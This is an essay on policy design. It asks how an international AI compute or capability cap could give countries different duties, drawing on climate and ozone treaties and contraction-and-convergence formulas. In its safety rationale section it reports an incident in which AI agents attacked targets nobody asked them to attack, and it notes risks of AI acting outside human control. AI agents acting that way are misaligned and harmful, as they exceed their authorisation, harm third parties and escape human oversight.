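# Differentiated obligations and catch-up allowances for AI caps: what climate treaties offer

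## What an AI cap is and why unequal duties are proposed

An AI cap is an international limit on how capable AI systems may become, or on the computing power behind them. No such cap is in force, though researchers have drafted several versions. In 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies called for slower development, which is a milder request than a cap. The parties negotiating a cap would start from very different positions, as parties to environmental treaties have. The 1992 UN climate convention addressed this problem through "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that all states share a duty to protect the climate but carry different burdens. Whether something similar could work for AI depends on what the cap would limit and who is ahead when it begins.

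### Ceilings and budgets

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Training is the stage at which a developer builds a model's abilities by having it process very large amounts of data. A training run is usually measured by its total number of FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. The research organisation Epoch AI describes computing capacity in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* as essential for developing, training and deploying AI, which helps explain why so many proposals to limit AI target it. Stocks of chips are commonly measured in H100-equivalents, which compare the performance of different chips with that of Nvidia's H100 processor, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) explains. The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time and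 the developers who build them.

A rough calculation converts one unit to the other. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 FLOP per second. If 100,000 of them run at 40 percent of that rate for 100 days, they complete a training run of about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

A cap can take two forms. A ceiling, like a speed limit, applies to any single AI system or training run and is the same for whoever builds it. A budget, like a fishing quota, limits a total, such as all the AI chips in the world, which the parties must then divide among themselves. Under a ceiling, a country may own any number of chips and train any number of models, provided that no single run exceeds the limit. Under a budget, a country could use its whole share on one enormous system unless a ceiling applied as well.

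*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes an upper limit on the compute used to train a single AI. Finke acknowledges that better training data and algorithms would keep improving models even if the limit were below the level commonly used today. Holding capability constant would therefore probably require lowering the limit from time to time. Finke also expects the limit to rise eventually, and recommends a fixed initial period during which a new international organisation would work out the conditions under which development could safely continue.

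The safety rationale for a freeze is that more capable AI could cause a catastrophe whoever builds it, in whatever country. Finke treats the important risks as risks to all of humanity, not only to the states that develop AI, and lists among them AI systems that act outside human control, engineered pandemics and the failure of military deterrence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave two reasons for more immediate alarm. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He argued that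 a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage.

### Why a freeze falls unevenly

Suppose an agreement caps AI systems at the level of the best existing one. The leading developers would have to stop improving their systems at once, while those behind could continue until they reached the same level, and a newcomer could do so years later. Although the rule is the same for everyone, the leaders would lose their advantage and the others would lose only the chance to overtake them.

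A freeze on chip totals, by contrast, keeps the leader ahead for as long as it lasts, because each country may keep what it has and none may add to it. This is grandfathering, which means allocating entitlements in proportion to what each party already has or uses. It puts late starters at a large disadvantage because the stock of chips has been growing so fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. A country that planned to build its data centres in 2028 would give up far more, relative to what it has now, than one that built them in 2025.

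Countries without frontier developers also face a choice between dependency and weakness, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). A state that adopts American or Chinese systems exposes itself to data theft, restrictions on service and worse terms of trade, while one that avoids them falls behind economically and militarily. The memo proposes that middle-sized economies pool their resources and build frontier models together, so it argues for more development, not a cap. A freeze would slow the widening of the gap that these countries fear, but it could make their dependency permanent if it also closed the frontier to newcomers.

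### Who holds the compute

Abecassis and colleagues take their figures for October 2025 from Epoch AI's dataset of GPU clusters (large groups of AI chips that work together). The United States had about 1,079,000 H100-equivalents, almost five times China's 231,000 and nearly fourteen times the 79,000 held by the other G7 members combined.

If each group could link all its counted chips together, which in practice it could not, the training run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP from the calculation above would take about nine days on the American chips, about six weeks on the Chinese chips and about four months on those of the other G7 countries. All three groups could reach a ceiling at that level, but they would differ in how often they could reach it and in how much compute remained for experiments and for serving customers.

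These counts cover only a small part of the world's chips. The website *US vs China*, which draws on the same dataset, puts its coverage at roughly 10 to 20 percent of global cluster performance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and the three October figures add up to about 8 percent of that. The Chinese number is especially uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) warned that Epoch's Chinese cluster data include only verified systems and should be treated as a lower bound. A March 2025 snapshot on *US vs China* lists 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 110,000 in China. The Chinese count doubled in the next seven months, but some of the increase may reflect newly identified clusters rather than newly built ones.

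Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggests how much compute the cluster count misses. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, within a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It equates the median with roughly a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of about two million H100-equivalents, more than eight times the October figure.

Better data show a larger American lead, despite the warning about Chinese undercounting, because the cluster dataset misses most American chips too. In October 2026, Epoch AI published estimates based on customs records and Chinese domestic production. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes for itself, a ratio of about seven to one. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the release, adds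 that the United States took 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026. It also puts China at about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, well above its share of compute, because Chinese buyers rely on less powerful chips and face export controls.

AI compute is thus becoming more concentrated even without a cap. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot obtain foreign memory chips. Permission to catch up would do little for a country that could not buy or make the hardware.

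National shares also don't show who uses or owns the chips. Epoch AI notes that the smuggling estimates exclude cloud compute that Chinese customers rent abroad, which American export controls generally permit. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The two leading countries are much closer in capability. Using an index that combines many tests of ability, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months. Finke uses the seven-month figure and assumes that the trend will continue.

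The most recent estimate is longer. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (27 November 2026), Ahmed wrote that Chinese models may fall behind by as much as nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Because this is a warning about how the gap may change, seven months remains the better-founded number.

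Other measures have moved in China's favour. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put China's performance gap with the US at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent.

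A gap of 3 percent and a gap of seven months can both be right. The percentages compare scores, and two models can score almost alike on a test where every strong model does well, even if one came out much later. Estimates in months can also mislead. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that models come out weeks or months apart and almost never have identical scores. Matching a Chinese model to the nearest American one above or below it will therefore overstate or understate the lag. The blogger prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's scores and compare the lines.

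For a freeze, months are the more useful unit because they indicate how long followers could keep advancing before they caught up. If American developers stopped today and Chinese developers kept up their recent pace, China would catch up in about seven months. This assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on learning from new American models, but concerns about distillation suggest that it partly does.

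China is months behind the United States in AI capability but has perhaps a seventh of its compute, so its position under a cap would depend on the cap's design. Under a ceiling it would be nearly equal to the United States, while under a budget based on present compute holdings it would be a distant second. Most other countries are far behind in both capability and compute.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

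On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei's essay, published on 12 September, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that the pace needed to slow.

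On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for American legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier more generally. It drew less support this time. Terry described a chilly reception outside Anthropic in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), although Mowshowitz counted OpenAI among those who also want to pace in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026), which may change the political setting.

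Amodei proposes a slowdown rather than a pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. His plan is meant to keep the United States ahead. The September essay promises time for safety work without the loss of the US lead, and the November essay would have the United States keep its export controls while it talks to China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei runs the company that is currently winning the race he proposes to slow. A government whose country is behind could similarly object that the United States would be seeking a slowdown while in the lead.

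An agreement stricter than Amodei's would need the consent of countries that are not in the lead. If it froze the leading countries at their current level, it would also have to settle whether the countries behind them could keep advancing, how far, and on what conditions.

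## How climate and ozone treaties give countries different duties

Negotiators of environmental treaties have set different duties for countries in four main ways. They have exempted less developed countries, allowed them extra time, given them room to grow within a shared total, or let every country choose its own target. The oldest of these arrangements, the ten-year delay in the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, predates the term "common but differentiated responsibilities" (CBDR).

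### Two reasons for asking more of some countries

The best-known wording of the principle is in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in June 1992. Under Principle 7, states have common but differentiated responsibilities "in view of the different contributions to global environmental degradation". Developed countries also acknowledge a responsibility of their own because of the pressure their societies put on the global environment and the technology and money they have.

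Those reasons are separate grounds for unequal duties. A country may owe more because it did more to cause the problem (contribution) or because it is able to do more about it (capacity). The Rio wording bases the principle on contribution alone, and capacity appears only in what the developed countries acknowledge about themselves. An earlier United Nations draft had put the two side by side, in a request that all states act according to their "respective responsibilities and capabilities".

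The UN climate convention (United Nations, 1992) also refers to both. Under Article 3.1, the parties should protect the climate "in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should therefore take the lead. The preamble notes that most past and current emissions came from developed countries, that emissions per person in developing countries were still low, and that developing countries' share of emissions would grow as they met their social and development needs. The parties therefore expected and accepted that developing countries would emit more.

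In 1992 the two grounds, past emissions and capacity, applied mostly to the same countries. But Russia, Ukraine and Poland had emitted heavily for decades and had little money to spare. The convention put them in Annex I, which lists the industrialised countries that had to act first, but left them out of Annex II, a shorter list of those that also had to pay. A country that had recently become rich could have plenty of capacity but a short history of emissions.

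Countries' contributions to emissions also change over time. In its 2025 advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, the International Court of Justice cited an estimate that 42 percent of human greenhouse gas emissions from the start of industrialisation to 2019 came after 1990. A list of the main contributors that was accurate in 1992 may no longer be accurate.

The distinction would matter for an AI agreement too. Chips and money measure a country's capacity fairly well, but its contribution to the risk of an AI catastrophe is much harder to measure than its carbon dioxide emissions.

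### Exemption: the Berlin Mandate and Kyoto

The climate convention sorts its parties into tiers. All parties must compile inventories of their emissions and run national programmes to limit climate change. Annex I countries must also adopt policies that limit emissions, with the aim of returning them to 1990 levels. Annex II countries must also provide money and technology. Any party on neither list counts as a developing country, so the category includes both Bangladesh and Kuwait.

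At their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, the parties concluded that the Annex I duties were inadequate. They agreed to negotiate numerical limits for Annex I countries and to introduce no new commitments for anyone else. *Global Climate Change* (Morrissey 1996), a report for the US Congress, reproduces this decision, known as the Berlin Mandate. The parties had therefore made the exemption a condition of the talks two years before they agreed on any country's target.

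The resulting Kyoto Protocol (United Nations, 1997) set binding targets for 37 industrialised states and the European Union. Each target was a percentage of the country's emissions in a base year, usually 1990. A country's total emissions limit for the five years from 2008 to 2012 was that percentage of its base-year emissions, multiplied by five. A country with a target of 92 percent and base-year emissions of 100 million tonnes could therefore emit 460 million tonnes over the period. Countries could buy allowances from other Annex I countries, sell what they did not need, or carry the surplus forward. Together, the targets were meant to bring Annex I emissions at least 5 percent below their 1990 level.

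Kyoto based the emissions limit for each country it bound on that country's own past emissions, an approach called grandfathering. Two countries with equal populations and equal percentage cuts could get very different limits if one had emitted more in 1990.

A developing country, by contrast, had no numerical limit on its emissions. It still had to report them and run a national programme, but under Article 4.7 of the climate convention, how far developing countries carry out their duties depends on whether developed countries provide the promised money and technology. Annex II countries had to pay the agreed full cost of reporting and the agreed incremental cost of other measures, meaning the extra cost of choosing the cleaner option. Developing countries could also earn money under Kyoto by hosting projects that cut emissions and selling the resulting credits to Annex I countries.

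The weak point was graduation, the move from the lighter duties to the heavier ones. Under the convention, a country joins Annex I only if it volunteers or if the other parties amend the list with its approval. No level of income or emissions moves a country automatically.

Morrissey records an early American complaint that the ministers' declaration at the 1996 climate conference made no provision for moving developing countries into Annex I as their economies and emissions grew. The chief US spokesman, Timothy Wirth, wanted a "graduation to compliance" for developing nations. Kyoto contained no such step, and the United States never ratified it. The parties agreed on a second round of targets, for 2013 to 2020, but the amendment containing them entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period, and they have not agreed on a third round.

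### Grace periods: Montreal and Kigali

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every party has to phase them out, but developing countries may start later. In its original 1987 wording, UNEP's *Article 5* allowed this delay only for developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person each year. Eligibility therefore depended on a country's actual use as well as its status as a developing country.

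A country that qualified could delay the controls for ten years "in order to meet its basic domestic needs". During that time, it could increase its consumption up to a limit of 0.3 kilograms per person a year. A country of 50 million people, for example, could consume up to 15,000 tonnes a year. After the delay, it had to make cuts from a baseline, which was the lower of its average consumption in 1995 to 1997 and the 0.3-kilogram limit. If the same country had averaged 0.1 kilograms per person in those years, its baseline would have been 5,000 tonnes.

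In 1987 the other parties promised only to "facilitate" aid and access to substitutes. In London in 1990 they created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay the agreed incremental costs of switching to substitutes. UNEP's current text of *Article 5* links developing countries' duties to this support. A developing country that has taken all practicable steps but cannot comply because the money or technology it received was inadequate may notify the treaty's secretariat. The parties must then consider the case at their next meeting, and until they decide, nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against that country.

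Under another clause, a developing country that cannot obtain enough of a controlled substance during its grace period can bring the problem to the other parties, who must decide what to do. An AI agreement with a catch-up allowance might need a similar clause, because export controls can limit a country's access to chips.

Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries graduate to stricter duties on fixed dates, without having to consent again at each step. For example, in 2013 they had to freeze their consumption of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry adopted as less harmful substitutes for CFCs, at the average of 2009 and 2010. They then had to cut consumption from that level by 10 percent in 2015, 35 percent in 2020 and 67.5 percent in 2025. They must reach zero in 2030, apart from a small allowance until 2040, mainly for servicing old equipment.

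A country's place in the group does not expire, however, so when the parties add a new class of chemicals, the same developing countries can receive a new delay. This happened in 2016 with the Kigali Amendment, which covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), further substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. By then the developing countries differed so much that the parties divided them into two groups. The parties also gave five former Soviet states slightly easier terms than other industrialised countries received. The UK Government's *Kigali Amendment* (2024) contains the main schedule for industrialised countries, and the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2016) contains the easier one.

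| Group | HFC baseline years | Share of HCFC baseline added | Limit as a percentage of the total baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most industrialised countries | 2011–2013 | 15% | 90 from 2019, 60 from 2024, 30 from 2029, 20 from 2034, 15 from 2036 |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 2011–2013 | 25% | 95 from 2020, 65 from 2025, 30 from 2029, 20 from 2034, 15 from 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–2022 | 65% | 100 from 2024, 90 from 2029, 70 from 2035, 50 from 2040, 20 from 2045 |
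| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 2024–2026 | 65% | 100 from 2028, 90 from 2032, 80 from 2037, 70 from 2042, 15 from 2047 |

China's first cut comes ten years after that of most industrialised countries, and India's comes thirteen years after. The baselines also help them. In 2016 the negotiators chose baseline years for developing countries that were still in the future, so those countries could increase their use of HFCs before measurement began. India's baseline period runs until the end of 2026.

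A future baseline has a drawback, since a country that consumes more during the measuring years earns a larger allowance for decades. The effect would be much stronger in AI. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of new chip sales grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. If a country's stock of compute grew at that rate, a baseline set two years ahead would let the country enter the freeze with about six times the compute it held when it signed.

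### Different numbers under one total: the European Union

The Kyoto Protocol allowed Annex I countries to pool their targets and divide the total among themselves. The fifteen countries then in the European Union each had a target of cutting emissions by 8 percent, but they used this option to redistribute the effort so that poorer members could grow. Portugal could raise its emissions 27 percent above the base year, while Germany had to cut its emissions by 21 percent. The European Commission (2001) proposed writing the arrangement into EU law, with an annex setting out each country's emission level for 2008 to 2012.

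The climate convention classed Portugal as a developed country, listing it in Annex I and also in Annex II, whose members had to help pay for others. These categories were too broad to show that Portugal was less developed than Germany, but the EU allowed for the difference.

Under Kyoto's general exemption, a developing country's emissions could grow without any other country having to make an additional cut, whereas Portugal's growth had to fit inside the EU's limit. That was easy because Portugal was small. Suppose one country emits 1,000 million tonnes a year and another emits 50 million. If the larger cuts its emissions by 21 percent and the smaller increases its emissions by 27 percent, their combined emissions still fall by almost 19 percent. If the two had started out equal, the same percentages would have raised the total by 3 percent. Generous growth allowances for countries that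 are behind are therefore more likely to push the total over the limit when those countries are large.

Kyoto also treated every member as complying if the group met its combined target, including any that emitted more than its own limit. If the group missed the target, each member was responsible for its own level in the internal agreement, jointly with the EU. A member allowed to increase its emissions received a larger allowance rather than money. It also had no permanent status to graduate from, because the division lasted for one commitment period and the members would have to negotiate the next one.

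### Self-set targets: the Paris Agreement

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments stopped using the annexes to decide which countries must have a target. Every party has to prepare a "nationally determined contribution", its own plan for limiting emissions, and submit a new one every five years. Each plan should go further than the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition" given its circumstances.

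The Paris Agreement still uses the terms "developed" and "developing", but it doesn't list which countries belong to each group for the duty to cut emissions. Under Article 4.4, developed countries should keep taking the lead with absolute reductions across their whole economies. Developing countries should strengthen their efforts, and the agreement encourages them to move towards economy-wide targets over time, without setting a date or threshold for the change. In the meantime, a developing country can choose a target that allows its emissions to grow, but more slowly than they otherwise would. Developing countries are also entitled to finance, technology and help with building expertise from developed countries.

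The International Court of Justice held that countries' "nationally determined" climate plans must together be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C, rejecting some governments' argument that the content of their plans was entirely up to them. Each country must seriously try to carry out its plan, but it does not break the law merely by missing its target if it used all the means at its disposal. Countries must also explain why they consider their plans fair, but no body assigns them a share of the global effort.

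The Global Observatory's *Whose Responsibility?* (2026) describes a tension between the Paris Agreement's two approaches to differentiation. The demand for ever greater ambition is based on what a country will become able to do, while the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) leaves room to consider what the country did in the past and how few resources it may have now. A government can appeal to whichever approach suits it better.

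Targets that countries set for themselves may also together fall short of the shared goal. At their first collective review, in 2023, the parties acknowledged that they were not on track to meet their goals and that holding warming to 1.5°C would take a 43 percent cut in global emissions between 2019 and 2030. A similar shortfall in an AI freeze would mean that there was no freeze, because a single country that set itself a high limit could take systems past the agreed level.

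### The 2025 court opinion

On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice issued an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change and what follows if they fail. The UN General Assembly had requested the opinion, which does not bind states but is the fullest statement by the UN's main court on common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR). The judges called CBDR a core guiding principle of the climate treaties and a form of equity. They kept both grounds for giving countries different duties: historical and current emissions, and present capabilities and national circumstances. In their view, the principle creates no new obligations but helps in interpreting existing ones, including some outside the climate treaties.

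The Court concluded that no country is permanently developed or developing, because the Paris Agreement added the words "in the light of different national circumstances" to the older formula. The judges wrote that a country's status "is not static" and has to be judged by its current circumstances. They described a spectrum from the most developed states to the least developed. In between they placed countries that have advanced considerably since 1992, some of which now emit a great deal and have the means to act on it. They named none of these countries, although China is the obvious example, and set no income or emissions threshold.

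The Court also considered the general duty of states to prevent serious environmental harm, which applies whether or not a treaty sets a target. How much a state must do depends on its means and increases as they grow. It cannot be determined simply by dividing countries into developed and developing. A lack of means also cannot justify "undue delay or a general exemption" from the duty to take care.

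This is compatible with Kyoto, which exempted developing countries from numerical limits but not from every duty. The judges described Kyoto's use of targets only for industrialised countries as an application of CBDR. Still, the opinion makes it harder for a country that has become rich to argue that it should keep a poor country's obligations.

It is unclear how much this will change. Jennifer Bansard, who leads the team that reports on UN environmental talks for the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, thinks the opinion may give negotiators new impetus to put CBDR into practice. But the opinion does not amend the 1992 annexes, and a country can still refuse to join Annex I. The Montreal parties avoided this problem by agreeing on the dates in advance, while the countries that would have to cut later still had something to gain from signing.

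## The contraction and convergence formula and the dispute over equal shares

Contraction and convergence is a plan to shrink a global emissions budget while moving national shares from their present size to equal shares per person by a set date. None of the climate treaties sets such a date. According to the Global Commons Institute's *Contraction & Convergence [C&C]*, a booklet of briefings and endorsements, Aubrey Meyer co-founded the institute in London in 1990, and the institute developed the plan over the next few years.

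### A compromise between two claims

Meyer wanted to settle an argument about how to divide a shrinking total of emissions. In the Global Commons Institute's *The Kyoto Protocol and the Emergence of "Contraction and Convergence"* (1998), he wrote that the United States favoured the same percentage cut for everyone, starting from shares based on economic output, which closely tracked emissions. India favoured shares based on population. By Meyer's figures, the United States had about 4 percent of the world's people in 1990 and 25 percent of its carbon dioxide emissions, while India had about 15 percent of the people and 3 percent of the emissions. Meyer proposed shares that would begin near the American position and end at the Indian one.

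The Global Commons Institute had already turned the idea into a draft treaty, *Contraction and Convergence*, in 1996. Under the draft, the parties would choose a safe concentration of carbon dioxide, work out a global budget for each year, and then calculate every country's share. The draft suggested 2045 as the convergence year, partly because it would be the centenary of the United Nations.

Starting from present emissions is grandfathering, which the draft justified on the practical grounds that immediate equal shares would be "neither acceptable nor feasible" for the industrialised countries in Annex I. This is a reason to give heavy emitters time, but it doesn't imply that they deserve larger shares. The better moral defence of grandfathering is that people built houses and power stations before anyone limited emissions and cannot replace them immediately. But this defence weakens with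 time, since it hardly covers a coal plant built after governments agreed that emissions must fall.

India introduced the model at the 1995 climate conference in Berlin, and a group of African governments formally proposed it in 1997. At Kyoto that December, the American delegation said such proposals contained "elements for the future", perhaps for a next agreement. The Global Commons Institute later counted this as agreement in principle, though the statement was weaker than that. The Kyoto Protocol included no convergence date.

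### How the formula works

In its simplest linear form, the plan needs two equations:

share = (1 − w) × starting share of emissions + w × share of population

entitlement = share × global budget for that year

The weight w rises in equal steps from 0 in the starting year to 1 in the convergence year. Halfway through, a country's share is the average of its starting share of emissions and its share of the world's population. After the convergence year, shares depend only on population, and all entitlements fall as the budget falls.

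Wittmann and Wolfsteiner (2023), in *Distribution of a Global CO2 Budget*, attribute this version to LIMITS, an EU-funded research project. In their account, the institute's own linear version applies the weight to the previous year's share instead of the starting share. This makes convergence much faster. If convergence takes 20 years and populations stay constant, the version with a fixed starting share closes half the gap between a country's starting share and its population share in the first ten years. The version that reweights the previous year's share closes about 97 percent of the gap in the same time.

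*Convergence formula*, the guide to an interactive climate model, contains another linear rule. Each year, a country closes 1/n of its remaining gap, where n is the number of years left. This produces the same straight line as the fixed starting share if populations stay constant, but the two can differ if populations change. Negotiators who agreed on "linear convergence by 2045" would therefore still have to agree on the equation.

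The institute also offered a non-linear version, in which w = exp(−a(1 − x)), where x is the fraction of the convergence period that has passed and a is a number that the parties choose. The higher a is, the later most of the change happens. Wittmann and Wolfsteiner quote Meyer's view that a value of 4 gives "an even balance". This is true over 20 years, when about 49 percent of the gap closes in the first ten. High emitters also avoid the sudden first-year drop that comes with a straight line, but they have to cut faster later.

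### An example with two convergence dates

In this example, a richer country of 25 million people emits 75 million tonnes a year, or 3 tonnes per person, and a poorer country of 75 million people emits 25 million tonnes, or a third of a tonne per person. Their joint annual budget falls in a straight line from 100 million tonnes to 50 million over 40 years, and their populations do not change. The table gives their entitlements, in millions of tonnes a year, under the formula with a fixed starting share.

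| Year | Budget | Poorer country, convergence in year 20 | Richer country, convergence in year 20 | Poorer country, convergence in year 40 | Richer country, convergence in year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 25.0 | 75.0 | 25.0 | 75.0 |
| 10 | 87.5 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 32.8 | 54.7 |
| 20 | 75.0 | 56.3 | 18.8 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 30 | 62.5 | 46.9 | 15.6 | 39.1 | 23.4 |
| 40 | 50.0 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 |

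With the early date, the poorer country's entitlement more than doubles in 20 years and then shrinks with the budget. With the later date, it grows by only 56 percent and peaks in year 30, so the poorer country has to start cutting ten years before it reaches equality. Its entitlement grows only while its share rises faster, in percentage terms, than the budget falls, and in year 30 both rates are 2 percent a year.

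The later date raises the richer country's total over the 40 years by about 375 million tonnes, or 31 percent, from about 1,210 million to about 1,580 million. Equal shares from the first day would have given it 750 million.

A country whose emissions per person start at the world average gets no room to increase them. Its share of the budget never changes, so its entitlement falls with the budget from the first year, even if the country industrialised recently and is still fairly poor.

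A very low emitter's entitlement may grow faster than its economy can use it, leaving a surplus that critics call "tropical hot air". If the country sells the surplus, money flows from richer countries to poorer ones and total emissions stay within the budget. Höhne and Moltmann (2009), in *Sharing the effort under a global carbon budget*, list this support for the least developed countries as a strength of contraction and convergence, but they also list the absence of such surpluses as a strength of a rival plan.

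Convergence would probably not happen without a rule of this kind. In *Convergence and Per Capita Carbon Emissions*, Stegman and McKibbin (2005) found strong evidence that many climate projections had no historical basis for assuming that countries would grow more alike.

### Rival ways to divide the budget

The formula counts only present emissions and population, so a newly industrialised country faces the same path as an old industrial power with the same emissions per person. To correct this, *Common but differentiated convergence (CDC)* (Höhne, den Elzen and Weiss, 2006) keeps the equal end point but lets developing countries join later. Industrialised countries begin to converge at once, and each developing country begins when its emissions per person reach a set percentage of the world average. Until then, a developing country receives no surplus allowances merely for being poor, but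 it may take on a voluntary target, which lets it sell allowances if it does better than the target and carries no penalty if it does worse.

In the two-country example, suppose the threshold is the world average and the poorer country's emissions grow by 2 percent a year. The poorer country would join in about year 31, when its rising emissions reached the falling average. Until then, the richer country would have to make deeper cuts to offset that growth.

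How long the delay lasts depends on the budget. In 2006 Höhne and colleagues found that developing countries could wait until they reached the world average, or about 50 percent above it if governments accepted a higher concentration of greenhouse gases. In 2009 Höhne and Moltmann modelled an 80 percent cut in global emissions from 1990 levels by 2050. To stay within that budget, developing countries had to join while still 22 to 35 percent below the average.

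Paul Baer, Tom Athanasiou and Sivan Kartha moved further away from equal shares with their Greenhouse Development Rights framework. It sets a development threshold of $7,500 in income per person a year, and nobody below that line has to contribute to climate policy. A country's capacity is the total income its people earn above the line. Its responsibility is its emissions since 1990, excluding those linked to income below the line. The framework combines capacity and responsibility, weighted equally, into an index. A country with 35 percent of the world's total on that index has to deliver 35 percent of the global cut, measured against what emissions would have been without climate policy.

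Under Greenhouse Development Rights, a rich country's duty to cut emissions can exceed its total emissions, so its entitlement is negative and it has to pay for cuts abroad. In a comparison by Höhne and Moltmann, commissioned by the environmental group WWF, industrialised countries' entitlements in 2050 were 157 percent below 1990 emissions under this method and about 95 percent below under either form of convergence. India could emit 240 percent more than in 1990 under Greenhouse Development Rights, but had to emit slightly less than in 1990 under convergence. China's emissions could grow by 10 percent under the first method, but had to fall by more than 70 percent under convergence. Höhne had helped to devise one of the three methods, though the comparison lists weaknesses in all of them. Its main criticism of Greenhouse Development Rights is that the method treats projected emissions as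 a fair baseline. The method would also give governments a reason to forecast high emissions, a problem contraction and convergence avoids because it doesn't use such forecasts.

A fourth approach gives people equal shares of all emissions over time, including past ones. In the March 2026 working paper *Climate Fairness and Growth*, Hale, Halling and colleagues calculated these shares for 162 countries. For each year from 1850 to 2022, they multiplied world emissions by a country's share of world population and subtracted what the country emitted. The sum of these differences is a credit for a country that emitted less than its share and a debt for one that emitted more. They then added this sum to the country's population share of the remaining budget, which they set at 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, enough for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

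Most advanced economies had strongly negative shares, meaning they had already emitted more than they would ever be entitled to. This was so even though the researchers discounted past emissions by 2 percent a year to allow for the decay of old carbon dioxide and the better technology available to latecomers. At that rate, a tonne emitted in 1900 counts for about 9 percent of a tonne emitted in 2022, which is a large concession to the countries that industrialised first.

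Hale and colleagues next asked whether poorer countries could grow rich within their shares. They assumed that each would reach the 2022 average income of advanced economies by 2050, and used records since 1950 to estimate how much emissions rise with income. Shares were large enough for all the low-income countries, but not for many middle-income countries. The unused shares came to about 180 billion tonnes, only 17 percent of the roughly 1,073 billion tonnes needed to cover overuse, historical debt and further development needs. If technology transfer let every country immediately match the advanced economies' relation between growth and emissions, which the researchers call implausible, the figure would rise to 38 percent. Under a budget that gives an even chance of staying below 2°C, it would be 82 percent without the technology transfer and 157 percent with it.

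Counting past emissions therefore changes how much each country owes, but it does not make the 1.5°C budget large enough. Meyer's own answer to historical responsibility was an earlier convergence date, which would give poorer countries more of the valuable early entitlements. In the two-country example, moving the date from year 40 to year 20 gives the poorer country more of these entitlements, but the richer country still gets well over its equal share of the 40-year total, and its earlier emissions do not count against it.

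### The moral case for equal shares

Meyer based equal shares on the idea that the atmosphere is a commons. Its capacity to absorb greenhouse gases safely is limited, nobody made it, and nobody has a better claim to it than anyone else. The Global Commons Institute wrote, "If the commons belongs to anybody, it belongs to everybody." The 1996 draft called national allocations "quotas" to stress that no state could own the atmosphere. Later the institute wrote of equal rights and tradable entitlements, which are closer to property. Equal shares of AI chips would need a different argument, because companies make and sell the chips.

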